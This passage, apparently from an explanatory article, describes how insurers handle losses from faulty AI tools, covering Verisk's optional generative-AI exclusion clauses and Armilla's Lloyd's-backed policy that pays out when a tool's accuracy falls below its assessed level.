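The accountant and the firm may both expect an insurer to pay, but some insurers are trying to avoid these risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Claims Journal reported in July that interest in AI exclusions was growing. Insurers are used to many small, separate losses, but one faulty model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers, whose claims would all arrive together.

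Others sell cover for this risk. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from underperforming AI tools. The policy pays out if the tool does worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but not for a single mistake. A software firm with such a policy would still have to pay for the ordinary errors it knew about when it launched the product. An accounting practice has more reason to check its professional indemnity policy for an AI exclusion, since the client is most likely to sue the practice.
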